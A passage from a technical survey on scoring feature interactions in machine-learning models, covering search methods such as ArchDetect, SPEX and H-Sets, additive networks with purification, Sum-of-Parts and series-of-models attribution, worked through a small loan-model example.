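Formula scores add up to a meaningful total only if no set makes two of the formulas true. In the three-way AND worth 6, the formulas "a and b", "a and c" and "b and c" each score 6, because the triple satisfies all three. Even three features allow 256 formulas that differ in meaning, since each formula can be true or false on each of the eight subsets. Schnake and colleagues search for the formula whose pattern of true and false best matches the terms of the division. The result is a readable summary, but it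 cannot show how much the smaller effects contributed.

### The dispute over "bad" and "awful"

Tsang and colleagues argue that an interaction score is the wrong number to show people. In their example of "bad" and "awful" from a film review, a coloured display would show the pair's positive Shapley-Taylor score in the same colour as praise. Integrated Hessians also gave no negative scores among its top-ranked interactions. They think the earlier methods confuse the strength of an interaction with its contribution to the prediction. They use the discrete derivative only to detect which features interact, and then score the group with ArchAttribute.

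A pair's group relevance and interaction score can disagree in sign and both be correct. Suppose "bad" alone changes the score for "positive" by −2, "awful" alone by −3, and both together by −4. The pair's group relevance is −4, and its interaction score is −4 + 2 + 3 = +1.

Interaction scores of this kind are common. Dhamdhere and colleagues found many in a model of house prices. When the predicted price was below average, the single scores were negative and the pair scores mostly positive, which they explain by correlated features that substitute for each other. In a review that a classifier rated negative, Tsai and colleagues found a score of +0.357 for "appalling waste", two insults whose meanings overlap. The score is much easier to interpret for "never" and "forgot", which each counted against the film in one review but together are praise. Their interaction score was +0.818. A reader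 who sees only the pair score cannot tell whether two negative words overlap or combine into praise.

The objection is therefore right about displays that show only interaction scores, but it is weaker against the scores themselves, because group relevance and interaction measure different things. Muschalik and colleagues treat them as separate families of scores. An editor who wants to know what deleting both words would do needs the group relevance of −4. If the editor deletes only "awful", the classifier's score rises by 2, not by the 3 that the word's separate effect suggests, and the interaction score of +1 explains the difference.

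Group relevance can also mislead when it is presented as the effect of a combination. In the loan model, a missed payment and a short history together score 2.5, although they don't interact. Calling that 2.5 a combination effect would suggest an interaction that the model does not contain. Tsang and colleagues avoid this by testing for interactions first, so their method also depends on the discrete derivative.

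If only one number can be shown per pair, group relevance is less likely to mislead readers about direction. A fuller explanation of "bad, awful" would list −2, −3 and +1, with their sum of −4. Oh's labels also avoid the problem, because they don't depend on whether the features raise or lower the output. With these numbers, both words are labeled "redundant", which explains why the pair's effect is smaller than the sum of its parts without using a plus sign.

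## Finding the combinations worth scoring

The loan model has three pairs and one triple, so we can score every combination by hand. A model with 30 features has 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and more than a billion subsets. At a thousand model runs per second, computing v(S) for every subset would take over 12 days for one applicant. With this many features, we have to search for a few promising combinations first and then estimate their scores.

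Most searches start with pairs. If a model contains a joint effect of several features, every pair of those features also interacts, as Tsang and colleagues point out, so a search can find the pairs first and build the larger sets from them. But whether a pair interacts can depend on the context, meaning which other features are present. In the three-way AND worth 6, for example, the first two features interact only when the third is present. No practical search tries every context, and many of the interactions the methods below miss appear only in contexts they skip.

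### Reading candidates from the trained weights

Neural Interaction Detection, which Michael Tsang and two co-authors introduced in 2018, needs no model runs at all. Two features can interact only if some unit in the network combines them, so the method looks for units in the first layer that give large weights to both:

1. For each first-layer unit, multiply the absolute weights along every path from the unit to the output and add up the products. This is the unit's influence.
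2. For each pair of features, multiply the unit's influence by the smaller of the two absolute weights with which the features enter the unit.
3. Add up the results over all units.

For larger sets, the method sorts each unit's incoming weights by size and forms only the sets containing the top two features, the top three, and so on. A unit with 30 inputs then yields 29 candidate sets instead of a billion.

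In the loan network, only one unit takes more than one feature as input. It computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a is a missed payment and b is high card use. Its influence is 3 and both weights are 1, so the pair of a and b gets a strength of 3 and the other pairs get 0.

Large weights do not guarantee an interaction. If the network computed a + 1.5c with a single unit, max(0, a + 1.5c), the pair of a and short history (c) would get a strength of 1. But this unit stays on for every applicant, so it only adds the two features. The method can also miss an interaction when the first layer passes each feature on separately and a later layer combines them, because it takes feature pairs only from the first layer. It also gives the same list for every applicant, including those for whom a given pair plays no role.

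### Testing pairs in two contexts

ArchDetect, the search method that Tsang and colleagues published with ArchAttribute, needs only the model's outputs. It works on one case at a time:

1. For each pair, compute the discrete derivative with all other features at their baseline values.
2. Compute it again with all other features at the applicant's values.
3. Square both results and average them.
4. Keep the strongest pairs, and merge any that share a feature into one set.

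The a–b pair in the loan model scores (3² + 3²)/2 = 9, and the other pairs score 0. Pairs share most of the runs they need, so 30 features take 2 × (1 + 30 + 435) = 932 runs with a single baseline. The number of runs grows with the square of the feature count, reaching about a million for 1,000 features.

The squaring matters for rules such as three-way XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one or all three of its features are present. The derivative of any pair is −2 without the third feature and +2 with it. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0 for all three pairs, so a search that ranks pairs by this index would miss the interaction. ArchDetect averages their squares, which gives each pair a score of 4, and merges all three features into one set.

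ArchDetect can miss interactions because it tests each pair of features in only two contexts. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 if at least three of five warning signs are present and 0 otherwise, and an applicant has all five. A pair's derivative is 1 when one of the other three signs is present and −1 when two are, but ArchDetect tests only the contexts where none or all of them are present, and the derivative is 0 in both. All ten pairs therefore score 0, even though the decision depends entirely on combinations of signs.

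Tsang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no joint effect of more than three features requires some of them to have the applicant's values and the others the baseline's. This is plausible for text, where the baseline is a meaningless blank, but less so for a loan file, where the baseline is a real person's clean record and the model may well respond to one clean entry among several bad ones. They also tested the idea on a sentiment classifier and an image classifier by adding random contexts to the original two, and the list of top pairs soon stopped changing much.

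Tsang and colleagues' main accuracy test used artificial functions of 40 features and measured how well each method ranked the pairs that truly interact above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On a sum of products, ArchDetect scored 1.0 and Neural Interaction Detection scored 0.94. On three functions that included ANDs of up to 20 features, ArchDetect again scored 1.0, while the other methods scored between 0.48 and 0.56. Tsang and colleagues chose these functions to suit ArchDetect's two contexts, so the test shows that the method works as designed but doesn't show that such functions are common.

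The merging step can also produce sets that are too large. If income interacts weakly with debt, debt with the age of the accounts, and so on through ten features, ArchDetect merges all ten into one set, although no effect involves more than two features. This can be checked with one extra run per merged set, which gives the set's v(G). Subtracting the Möbius coefficients of the set's single features and pairs, already known from the baseline context, leaves zero if the set is only a chain of pairs. In that case, it is better to report the pairs than the merged set.

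Oh reduces the number of runs further by working in two stages. The first ranks each feature by its interaction with all the others combined, averaging absolute values over background records so that positive and negative values don't cancel. The second tests only pairs among the top 12 features. For 100 features, this takes about 267 runs per background record, compared with about 5,050 for testing every pair. On models fitted to data generated by known rules, 86 to 91 percent of Oh's top-ranked pairs were correct, compared with 91 to 95 percent for dedicated interaction indices.

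Oh's pair test keeps all other features at the applicant's values, so it misses interactions between two features when another feature can produce the same output. If a model outputs 1 when at least one of three features is present, and all three are present, removing any two leaves the output at 1. The first stage flags all three features, but the second stage pairs none of them.

### Growing pixel sets from second derivatives

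A photograph has far too many pixels for pair tests. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use second derivatives of the output instead, which software can compute for one pixel paired with each of the others at once. The search has five steps:

1. Divide the image into segments with a standard segmentation model.
2. Take the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score in any segment as the seed.
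3. Compute the second derivatives between the seed and all other pixels, and add those above a threshold of 0.5 to the set.
4. Repeat from the added pixels until the set has 2,000 members or no more qualify.
5. Start again with a seed from another segment, until there are five sets.

Like Integrated Hessians, the method has to replace the network's ReLU units with a smooth approximation. Mehrotra and colleagues say they use the segments to favor merging pixels from the same region, but their printed algorithm uses the segments only to choose seeds.

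H-Sets took an average of 16 to 46 seconds per image, depending on the network and dataset, while Integrated Gradients took well under a second. Its heat maps had the best faithfulness scores in all eight combinations of network and dataset, meaning that replacing their highest-scoring pixels reduced accuracy the most. But further tests on the same networks make it unclear how much the second derivatives contribute. On one network, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 hardly changed the faithfulness score, which stayed between 0.37 and 0.41, and reducing the maximum set size from 2,000 to 250 pixels raised it from 0.37 to 0.42. Choosing the seeds at random had a larger effect, lowering the score on another network from 0.26 to 0.17. Much of the benefit may come from starting at pixels that Integrated Gradients already ranks highly.

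The search measures curvature only at the input, so it can miss an interaction that took effect earlier on the path from the baseline. In the loan network, the unit max(0, a + b − 1) is well past its kink for our applicant. With the approximation that Mehrotra and colleagues use and a smoothing constant of 0.1, the second derivative for a and b is about 0.26. A threshold of 0.5 would reject the pair, even though its interaction is 3. If the network computed the term as the product 3ab, the second derivative would be 3 and the pair would pass.

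The method also keeps only positive second derivatives. Two bright patches that can replace each other as evidence usually have a negative second derivative against a black baseline, so the method does not put them in the same set.

### Sparse recovery for long texts

A long document may have hundreds of words or sentences, and a large language model is expensive to run. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, handle inputs with up to about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few combinations matter. They mask different parts of the text, record the model's output each time, and write the output as a sum of parity terms:

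f(S) = Σ_T F(T) · (−1)^(number of features in both S and T).

Each set T has one coefficient F(T), and the term for T changes sign whenever one of the set's features is added or removed. The empty set's coefficient is a constant equal to the average output. The loan model has only four other nonzero coefficients: −1.25 for a, −0.75 for b, −0.75 for c and 0.75 for the a–b pair. Apart from the signs, these are the scores against the half-and-half population, because the parity form treats every feature as present half the time. The coefficients can be converted into any of the usual indices. For example, the Möbius coefficient of a and b is 4 × 0.75 = 3.

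SPEX finds the large coefficients without listing all the sets:

1. Choose 256 masks that follow a random algebraic pattern. Their outputs reveal 256 sums, each of which adds up many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the runs with a fixed group of features flipped in every mask. A coefficient changes sign if its set shares an odd number of features with the flipped group. Flipping only a, for example, reverses the coefficients of a and the a–b pair but not those of b and c.
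3. Read the set's members from the pattern of sign changes. SPEX chooses the flipped groups from an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a receiver reconstruct a garbled message, so it needs far fewer groups than features and tolerates some wrong signs.
4. Do all this for three different patterns of masks. Once a coefficient is known, subtract it from every sum that contains it, which often leaves another coefficient on its own. Continue until nothing changes.

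For 100 features and combinations of up to five, this takes about 20,000 model runs. There are 75 million sets of exactly five features.

Kang and colleagues found that the recovered terms predicted the output on randomly masked texts up to 20 percent better than single-feature scores did. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. The researchers also examined why the 2024 model GPT-4o mini failed on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. SHAP attributed the failure mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

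The comparison with human annotations shows that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but not that it combines them correctly. The measure that Kang and colleagues use gives a full score to any set containing only sentences the annotators marked, even a set of one. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are a flat list, while SPEX produces combinations, and that the tests cover only a handful of datasets.

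*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model runs by about a factor of ten. It relies on the fact that important large combinations usually contain important smaller ones. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, when one feature was dropped from a set with a large coefficient, the remaining set also had a large coefficient more than 80 percent of the time. Boosted decision trees learn such nested patterns well, because they split on one feature and then split each branch on another feature that matters there. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs, and calculates the trees' parity coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the full set of trees. The time needed fell by only a factor of three to five, because fitting the trees also takes time.

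A three-way XOR is an ideal case for SPEX because, apart from the constant, it has only one parity coefficient, for all three features together. It is one of the worst cases for ProxySPEX because no first split reduces a tree's error. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse when the interactions are few but not nested.

Both methods would miss an AND of 20 words. If each word is present half the time, all 20 appear together in about one mask in a million, so the effect almost never shows up in the outputs. ArchDetect would find it easily because one of its contexts leaves all the other words in place.

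### Estimating the scores of chosen combinations

Most searches give only a rough ranking, so the next step is to estimate a proper index for the chosen combinations. A sampling estimator draws random contexts, computes the discrete derivative in each and averages the results. For a pair in the three-way AND worth 6, the derivative is either 0 or 6 and the Shapley interaction index is 3, so a single draw is always off by 3. A hundred draws reduce the typical error to 0.3 and take up to 400 runs of the classifier. Stratified estimators average separately over contexts of each size and then combine the averages, which helps when the output depends mainly on how many features are present.

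Regression estimators extend Kernel SHAP by fitting scores for single features and pairs at the same time, so every run helps estimate every score. With 30 features, there are 465 scores, so the fit needs at least 465 runs and preferably several times more. Including triples raises the total to 4,525 scores.

Muschalik and colleagues compared these estimators in their *shapiq* benchmark on 100 problems, mostly small enough to compute the exact scores from all subsets. Regression did best at explaining individual predictions, but stratified sampling did best at measuring how much each part of a training set contributes to a model's accuracy, where the number of parts matters a lot. The regression methods became less accurate when large combinations dominated.

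Regression is therefore a sensible default for explaining a classifier's decision. However, the benchmark is from 2024 and computed exact values by enumeration only for problems with up to 16 features, so it is a poor guide to which estimator works best on a 300-word text.

### Exact scores with tensor methods

Two recent methods compute interaction indices exactly by treating the list of all v(S) as a table with one yes/no axis per feature. A "tensor train" stores the table as a chain of small matrices, one per feature, and recovers any entry by multiplying along the chain. The loan model fits this form well because going through a, b and c in order requires tracking only the running total and whether a was present.

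Hasegawa and Okada (2025) prove in *Interaction Tensor SHAP* that the weights in the Shapley-Taylor index can be written as a short chain of matrices. If the value function can be written this way too, a parallel computer can calculate each score quickly even with many features. If the value function is an arbitrary network of tensors, the problem is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. The result is mainly theoretical, because a trained classifier doesn't come in this form and someone would first have to find a chain that fits it.

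Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, assume nothing about the model. They show that the formula for the Faithful Shapley index can itself be written as a short chain, because its correction terms depend only on the sizes of two sets. The algorithm goes through the features one by one and keeps two counters. For combinations of up to three features, their average times were:

| Features | Kim and Lee's method | *shapiq*, exact mode | Direct formula |
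|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 ms | 2.5 ms | 21.7 ms |
| 14 | 25 ms | 2.0 s | 6.9 s |
| 16 | 156 ms | out of memory | over 1 hour |
| 20 | 7.95 s | out of memory | over 1 hour |

These times depend only on the number of features and the order of the combinations, so they don't include running the model. The method needs v(S) for every subset, and Kim and Lee averaged each value over 100 background records. With 20 features, that comes to about 105 million predictions. Kim and Lee put the practical limit at about 25 features.

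Within that limit, exact calculation can be worth the extra model runs. With 14 features, it takes 16,384 runs, one for each subset, and has no sampling error. Sampling methods given 10,000 runs still had typical errors of 0.15 to 0.40.

### Choosing a method

The numbers of runs below are for one case and one baseline. Averaging over 100 background records usually multiplies them by 100.

| Features | Access needed | Cost per case | Method |
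|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 15 | outputs | up to 32,768 runs | all subsets, with no search |
| 15 to 25, fast model | outputs | up to 34 million runs | all subsets, with the method of Kim and Lee |
| 15 to 100 | outputs | 932 runs for 30 features, 10,102 for 100 | ArchDetect |
| Up to a few hundred, small budget | outputs | about 2n + 66 runs | Oh's two stages |
| 60 to 500 words, sentences or patches | outputs | about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 features | ProxySPEX |
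| Up to about 1,000 | outputs | tens of thousands of runs | SPEX |
| Pixels | gradients | 16 to 46 seconds | H-Sets |

Anyone with access to the weights can also run Neural Interaction Detection first and test its candidates with one of the other methods, since the first step takes almost no time. For a long document, it often helps to score sentences before words. Scoring 20 sentences instead of 300 words reduces the number of runs ArchDetect needs from about 90,000 to 422.

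When the budget allows two searches, ArchDetect and ProxySPEX work well together because each finds combinations the other misses. ArchDetect keeps nearly all or nearly none of the features, so it can find an AND of 20 words, which ProxySPEX misses because it keeps only about half. ProxySPEX can find a rule that needs three of five warning signs, which ArchDetect misses. If the budget allows only ArchDetect, adding a few random contexts to its two fixed ones gives it a chance of finding that kind of rule too.

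## Scoring inputs in networks built as sums of sub-models

The methods so far take a finished network and work out what each feature or combination contributed. An additive network leaves much less to work out. Its logit is the sum of the outputs of small networks, each of which reads only one feature or a few, so each output is already the score of the features that went into it. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, give the general formula:

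F(x) = b + Σ_T f_T(x_T),

where b is a constant, T runs over a chosen list of feature sets, and the sub-model f_T reads only the features in T. The order of the network is the size of its largest set. All the sub-models feed straight into the sum; models that feed other models need different methods.

The loan model already has this form. Its sub-models output a, 3ab and 1.5c, so our applicant's scores are 1 for the missed payment (a), 3 for the missed payment together with high card use (b), and 1.5 for the short history (c). They add up to 5.5, and the constant of −2 brings the logit to 3.5. One run of the network gives all the scores, without sampling orders or picking a propagation rule.

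Agarwal and colleagues introduced the first-order version, the neural additive model, in 2021. It has one small network per feature, and ordinary backpropagation trains them all together. Plotting each network's output against its feature produces curves that show everything the model does.

A first-order network cannot represent the product 3ab. On the half-and-half population, the best least-squares fit adds 1.25 to the logit for a missed payment and subtracts 1.25 for a clean record. It likewise adds or subtracts 0.75 for each of b and c. The resulting logit is off by 0.75 for every applicant. For an applicant with high card use and a short history but no missed payment, the fit gives a logit of 0.25 instead of −0.5, so the lender would wrongly decline.

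### Choosing which pairs get a sub-model

Adding a sub-model for every pair solves this problem but soon becomes too expensive. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, train their network in three stages:

1. Train the single-feature sub-models with no pairs in the network. Rank them by how much their outputs vary across the data, and keep the smallest number of top-ranked ones that brings the validation loss within 1 percent of its minimum.
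2. Compute the residuals, which are the part of the outcome that the single features leave unexplained. Rank the pairs by how well a small tree-like model of each pair predicts these residuals, train sub-models for the top 20, and prune them in the same way.
3. Retrain all the remaining sub-models together.

Yang and colleagues call this pruning sparsity. They also impose heredity, which admits a pair only if at least one of its features has kept its own sub-model. This shortens the search, but it would exclude a pair whose features each have no effect on average. For example, if two features are each present half the time, independently of each other, neither has an average effect on a rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is present. On a bank marketing dataset, dropping the heredity constraint did not change the results. A third constraint, marginal clarity, keeps single-feature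 effects separate from pair effects.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on an artificial function of 100 features, of which only six mattered. With 10,000 records, it kept exactly those six features and the two pairs that interact. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model that uses boosted trees as its sub-models, kept all 100 features and 20 pairs because it has no pruning step.

*Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2024) describes a method that chooses features and pairs during training. The number of sub-models is fixed in advance. At first, each single-feature sub-model takes as input a weighted mix of all the features, and each pair sub-model takes two such mixes. The weights in a mix add up to 1, and training adjusts them along with the other parameters. Over the first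 4,000 training steps, a temperature setting falls from 1 to 0.01, which pushes one weight in each mix towards 1 and the rest towards 0. Kishimoto and colleagues then fix the chosen features and continue training.

A network with one sub-model for each of 500 features and each pair of them has 125,250 sub-models and 850 million parameters. The version with 500 single-feature slots and 500 pair slots has 7.5 million parameters. Choosing features during training also worked better than choosing them beforehand in most tests. On small images of clothing, accuracy was 57 percent with 50 pixels chosen in advance by a standard statistical measure and 82 percent with 50 chosen during training.

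The combinations can also come from a stronger model. *Higher-Order Causal Structure Learning with Additive Models* (2025) trains an ordinary network, searches it for interactions of any order, and then trains an additive network with a sub-model for each one. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) take a large network pre-trained on many artificial tables, fit it to the data, run SPEX on each record, and keep the combinations that come up most often. Their final models use boosted trees as sub-models. Across 79 small datasets, these models had an average rank of 3.5 out of nine on regression and 3.1 on classification, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for models whose pairs came from the usual search on residuals. The relevance scores describe the additive model, not the large network the combinations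 came from.

### What the interactions add to accuracy

Kishimoto and colleagues compared additive networks with and without pairs on six classification datasets, with these test accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Features | One sub-model per feature, no pairs | 500 single features and 500 pairs | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movements recorded by a phone | 561 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
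| Spoken letters | 617 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
| Images of clothing | 784 | 86.3 | 89.5 | 91.0 |
| Epsilon (competition data) | 2,000 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 89.7 |
| Guillermo (competition data) | 4,296 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 5,000 | 97.2 | 96.1 | 97.3 |

Adding feature pairs improved results by about three points on two datasets and made little difference on the others. A person can't realistically inspect 1,000 plots, so the smaller version with 50 single features and 50 pairs is more relevant to explanation. It reached 86.3 percent on the clothing images, the same as with 784 single-feature sub-models, and 79.1 percent on Guillermo.

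*Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues, 2024) adds sub-models for the ten pairs of features whose single-feature sub-models depend on each other most in the fitted network. On a dataset about the drag of yachts, this reduced the loss from 1.81 to 0.76, compared with 1.37 for a tree ensemble free to combine all the features. But on the paper's five small classification datasets, the pairs changed the loss by at most 0.02, which is within the noise.

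There is less evidence on higher orders. In a paper mainly about certified minimal reasons for additive networks, Refaeli and colleagues trained networks of order two, three and four on bike rental data, restricting which features could interact, and got accuracies of 91.6, 91.8 and 93.0 percent. An unrestricted network of order two reached 92.3 percent, more than the restricted network of order three. For most tabular data, then, it makes sense to start with a few pairs of features and add larger sets only if accuracy clearly improves.

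### Identical predictions with different scores

The formula does not determine which sub-model an effect belongs to. In the loan network, the sub-model for a can output a while the pair's sub-model outputs 3ab, or the sub-model for a can output 0 for everyone while the pair's outputs a + 3ab. Both versions give every possible applicant the same logit. Our applicant's missed payment scores 1 and the pair scores 3 in the first version, compared with 0 and 4 in the second. A lender using the second version would tell the applicant that the missed payment counted only in combination with high card use, which is false because the missed payment would add 1 even without it.

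The usual first step is to centre the sub-models. Bouchiat and colleagues subtract each sub-model's average output over the data, because the outputs can drift up or down during training as long as their sum stays the same. The constant then absorbs the averages. But centring doesn't determine how to divide the effect of a between its own score and the pair's. On the half-and-half population, the first network's scores become 0.5 for a and 2.25 for the pair, and the second network's become 0 and 2.75.

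Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, settle it with a stricter rule. A pair's output must average zero for every fixed value of either feature, and not just overall. Their algorithm, purification, gets there by moving averages out of the pair. In the first loan network, the pair outputs 3 when a and b are both present and 0 otherwise:

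1. For people without a missed payment, the pair's output is always 0. For people with one, it is 0 or 3, with an average of 1.5. Move these averages of 0 and 1.5 to the sub-model for a. The pair now outputs 0 without a missed payment, and −1.5 or 1.5 with one.
2. For people with low card use, what remains averages −0.75, and for people with high card use it averages 0.75. Move these averages to the sub-model for b. The pair now outputs 0.75 when a and b are both present or both absent, and −0.75 otherwise.
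3. Centre the single-feature sub-models and move their averages to the constant.

The second network ends up with the same sub-models. For larger sets, the algorithm starts at the highest order and works down. It has to repeat the steps if some combinations are more common than others, but Lengerich and colleagues found that the first pass moves nearly everything.

Purification needs a table of outputs, which a neural sub-model with continuous inputs doesn't have. One can approximate the sub-model with a table, or use the procedure in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022). The procedure fits a sum of two single-feature curves to the output of a pair's sub-model, subtracts the curves from that output, and adds them to the single-feature sub-models.

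| Loan network | Constant | a | b | c | a–b pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a in its own sub-model | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Effect of a inside the pair | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| First row, centred | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Second row, centred | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Either network, purified | 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Purified, a and b usually occur together | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.3 |

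### The convention behind purification

Purification assigns single features everything they can explain on average and the pair only the remainder. The purified scores equal the earlier scores against the half-and-half population because the rule compares the applicant with the average person. One could instead require each sub-model to output 0 whenever any of its features has the clean applicant's value. That rule is equally strict and gives the scores in the first row of the table, which are the Möbius coefficients for the clean baseline. An additive network therefore still requires a choice of baseline.

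The convention makes familiar rules harder to recognize. Lengerich and colleagues show that "both features are present" and "at least one is present" have the same purified interaction, apart from its sign. Each rule consists of two single-feature effects plus a term that depends only on whether the features agree.

The result also depends on the population. Suppose missed payments and high card use occur together more often than by chance, so that 40 percent of people have both, 40 percent have neither, 10 percent have only missed payments, and 10 percent have only high card use. The pair's score for our applicant drops to 0.3, although the model is the same. If the two features always occurred together, the rule would no longer determine a unique answer.

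Lengerich and colleagues found that these choices changed the estimated effects when they trained additive tree models to imitate COMPAS, a system that US courts use to predict reoffending. In a model that didn't fit the single effects first, many single effects had the opposite sign from those in other models, and purification removed most of the disagreement. The size of the effects also depended heavily on the population used for the averages. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified effect of latitude and longitude implied that the most expensive property was in the Pacific Ocean.

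GAMI-Net is trained with a marginal clarity penalty meant to prevent the problem. The penalty multiplies a single-feature sub-model's output by the pair's output for each record, averages the products, and adds the absolute value of the average to the loss. It is zero for purified sub-models, but it is also zero if the sub-model for a outputs 0 for everyone, as in the second loan network. The order of training matters more. In the loan example with independent features, fitting the single effects first gives exactly the purified scores and leaves only the ±0.75 for the pair. But when Lengerich and colleagues purified tree models trained in this order on hospital data, the effect of one blood test still changed substantially, so purifying the finished network is a sensible precaution even when the single effects are fitted first.

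### Sum-of-Parts

One sub-model per pixel or word would be of little use, because a single pixel carries almost no information about what a photograph shows. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that forms groups of features for each input and adds up one prediction per group. The paper motivates this design with a proof that scores for single features must be wrong in cases where group scores can be exact.

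The proof uses two kinds of error. The deletion error for a set of features is the difference between the drop in output when we remove the set and the sum of the scores involved. The insertion error is the corresponding difference when we add the set to a blank input. You et al. add up each error over all possible sets and look for the scores that minimize the total.

Individual feature scores cannot match every removal from the three-way AND worth 6, because removing one, two or all three features always lowers the output by 6. A score of 6 for each feature is right for single removals, but the scores add up to 12 for two features and 18 for three. Scores of 3 each give the lowest total error over the seven possible removals, which is 12. The Shapley values of 2 each have a total error of 18. A single score of 6 for the whole group, which counts as lost when any member is missing, has no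 error.

You et al. write the search for the best scores as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that gives a provable lower bound on the error. For insertion, they use a sum of two overlapping ANDs because a single AND is easy to score, since scores of zero are wrong only for the full set. They also prove that any polynomial whose terms use m different sets of features needs at most m groups for both errors to be zero.

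Lower bounds calculated for up to 20 features show that the total error grows exponentially. The average error per set falls, however, because the number of sets doubles with each added feature while the fitted curves grow by a factor of about 1.9 for deletion and 1.2 for insertion. The bounds apply to the scores, not the accuracy of the predictions. A network they cover may weight each feature's sub-model according to the whole input, so the network could predict perfectly and still have scores with a large deletion error.

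Sum-of-Parts turns an existing classifier into a group-based one in four steps:

1. An attention module scores the image patches or words and forms up to 20 groups, each with the top fifth of the features under a different set of scores. Groups can overlap.
2. The original classifier, which stays unchanged, makes a prediction from each group with everything else masked.
3. A second attention module gives each group a weight, which is zero for many groups.
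4. The output is the sum of the predictions, each multiplied by its weight.

Training adjusts only the two attention modules and uses only the correct classes, without examples of good groups. On ImageNet photographs, Sum-of-Parts had an error rate of 26.7 percent. Two earlier networks that also build their predictions from parts of the image had error rates of 50.1 and 53.7 percent. The next best method, which ran the classifier on only the fifth of the image with the highest SHAP scores, had an error rate of 30.6 percent. The groups from Sum-of-Parts also matched the outline of the object better than those of any other method. But the original classifier had an error rate of 9.7 percent, so Sum-of-Parts made almost three times as many mistakes. The increase was smaller on a reading comprehension task, where the error rate rose from 31.8 to 36.6 percent.

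The number of groups probably explains much of Sum-of-Parts' lead over the SHAP version. With two groups instead of five, its error rate was 6 points higher, which would put it slightly behind the single-group SHAP version. Using more than five groups brought no further improvement.

### What happens inside a group

A sub-model that reads a whole group returns one number but doesn't show how the group's features produced it. A loan network with a single sub-model for a, b and c would still count as additive, but its only score, 5.5, would explain nothing. The proof by You and colleagues has the same weakness, since its zero-error solution for an AND is one group containing every feature. In Sum-of-Parts, each group also passes through the complete original classifier, which is as hard to understand as before.

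For pairs, a heat map answers this objection well by showing the sub-model's output for every combination of values. For two yes/no features, it has only four entries. Yang and colleagues stop at pairs partly because larger sets are harder to interpret. Somewhat larger groups are still manageable because the sub-model is itself a small model. With ten features, 1,024 runs give exact interaction scores for every combination of those features.

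Neither approach works for a group that covers a fifth of a photograph. You et al. can correctly reply that when features act jointly, any division of the group's score among them must be wrong somewhere. But the patches in a group may not all act jointly, because every group has to contain a fifth of the image and some patches may be there only to meet that requirement. The group can still be informative if it matches something people recognise. In maps of matter in the universe, many groups covered voids, which are regions with little matter, or dense clusters. In predicting the overall density of matter, voids had an average weight of 51 percent and clusters 34 percent. A cosmologist can use these weights to decide where to look, though they don't explain how the network used the voids and clusters.

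The module that forms the groups has already seen the whole image, so it could pick shapes that give away the class, and the groups' content would then hardly matter. To test this, You and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the class from the shapes of the groups alone. The network got 0.1 percent right, no better than chance, compared with 13.4 percent for groups from one of the gradient-based methods. The shapes therefore don't seem to reveal the class, but the rest of the image still affects which groups form, so a patch outside every group can change the prediction even though it has no score.

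## Scoring inputs across models in series and layers inside a network

Many decisions come from models in series, where one model's output is another's input, rather than from a sum of sub-models. A credit bureau turns a payment history into a score, and a bank's model takes that score as one of its inputs. Engineers also build models in series when they use an image network to compute features for a second classifier, or when they use stacking, where a final model learns from the predictions of several others.

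Scoring only the last model's inputs might tell an applicant "your credit score counted most", but it doesn't explain the credit score. Garouani, Barhrhouj and Teste (2025), in *XStacking*, call a stack a "nested black-box structure" for this reason. They compute Shapley values for the base models and add these values to the final model's inputs, but this requires training a new stack.

Another option is to wrap the whole chain in a single function and apply a method that needs only its outputs. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) does this for a credit-risk system in which a network combines five base models. The paper points out that scores from one base model would describe a model that doesn't make the decision. This approach is sound, but it requires running every model in the chain on altered records, and a bank usually can't do that with a credit bureau's model.

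### The generalized rescale rule

G-DeepSHAP, the method in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, scores each model separately and then links the results. It extends DeepLIFT's rescale rule from the units of one network to whole models:

1. Take one baseline, and score the inputs of the last model with a method that satisfies completeness.
2. Divide each input's score by that input's change from the baseline to the applicant.
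3. Multiply this ratio by the scores that the earlier model's own features receive for the same change.
4. If a feature reaches the output by several routes, add up the results. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for any models further back.
5. Do all this for every baseline and average the final scores.

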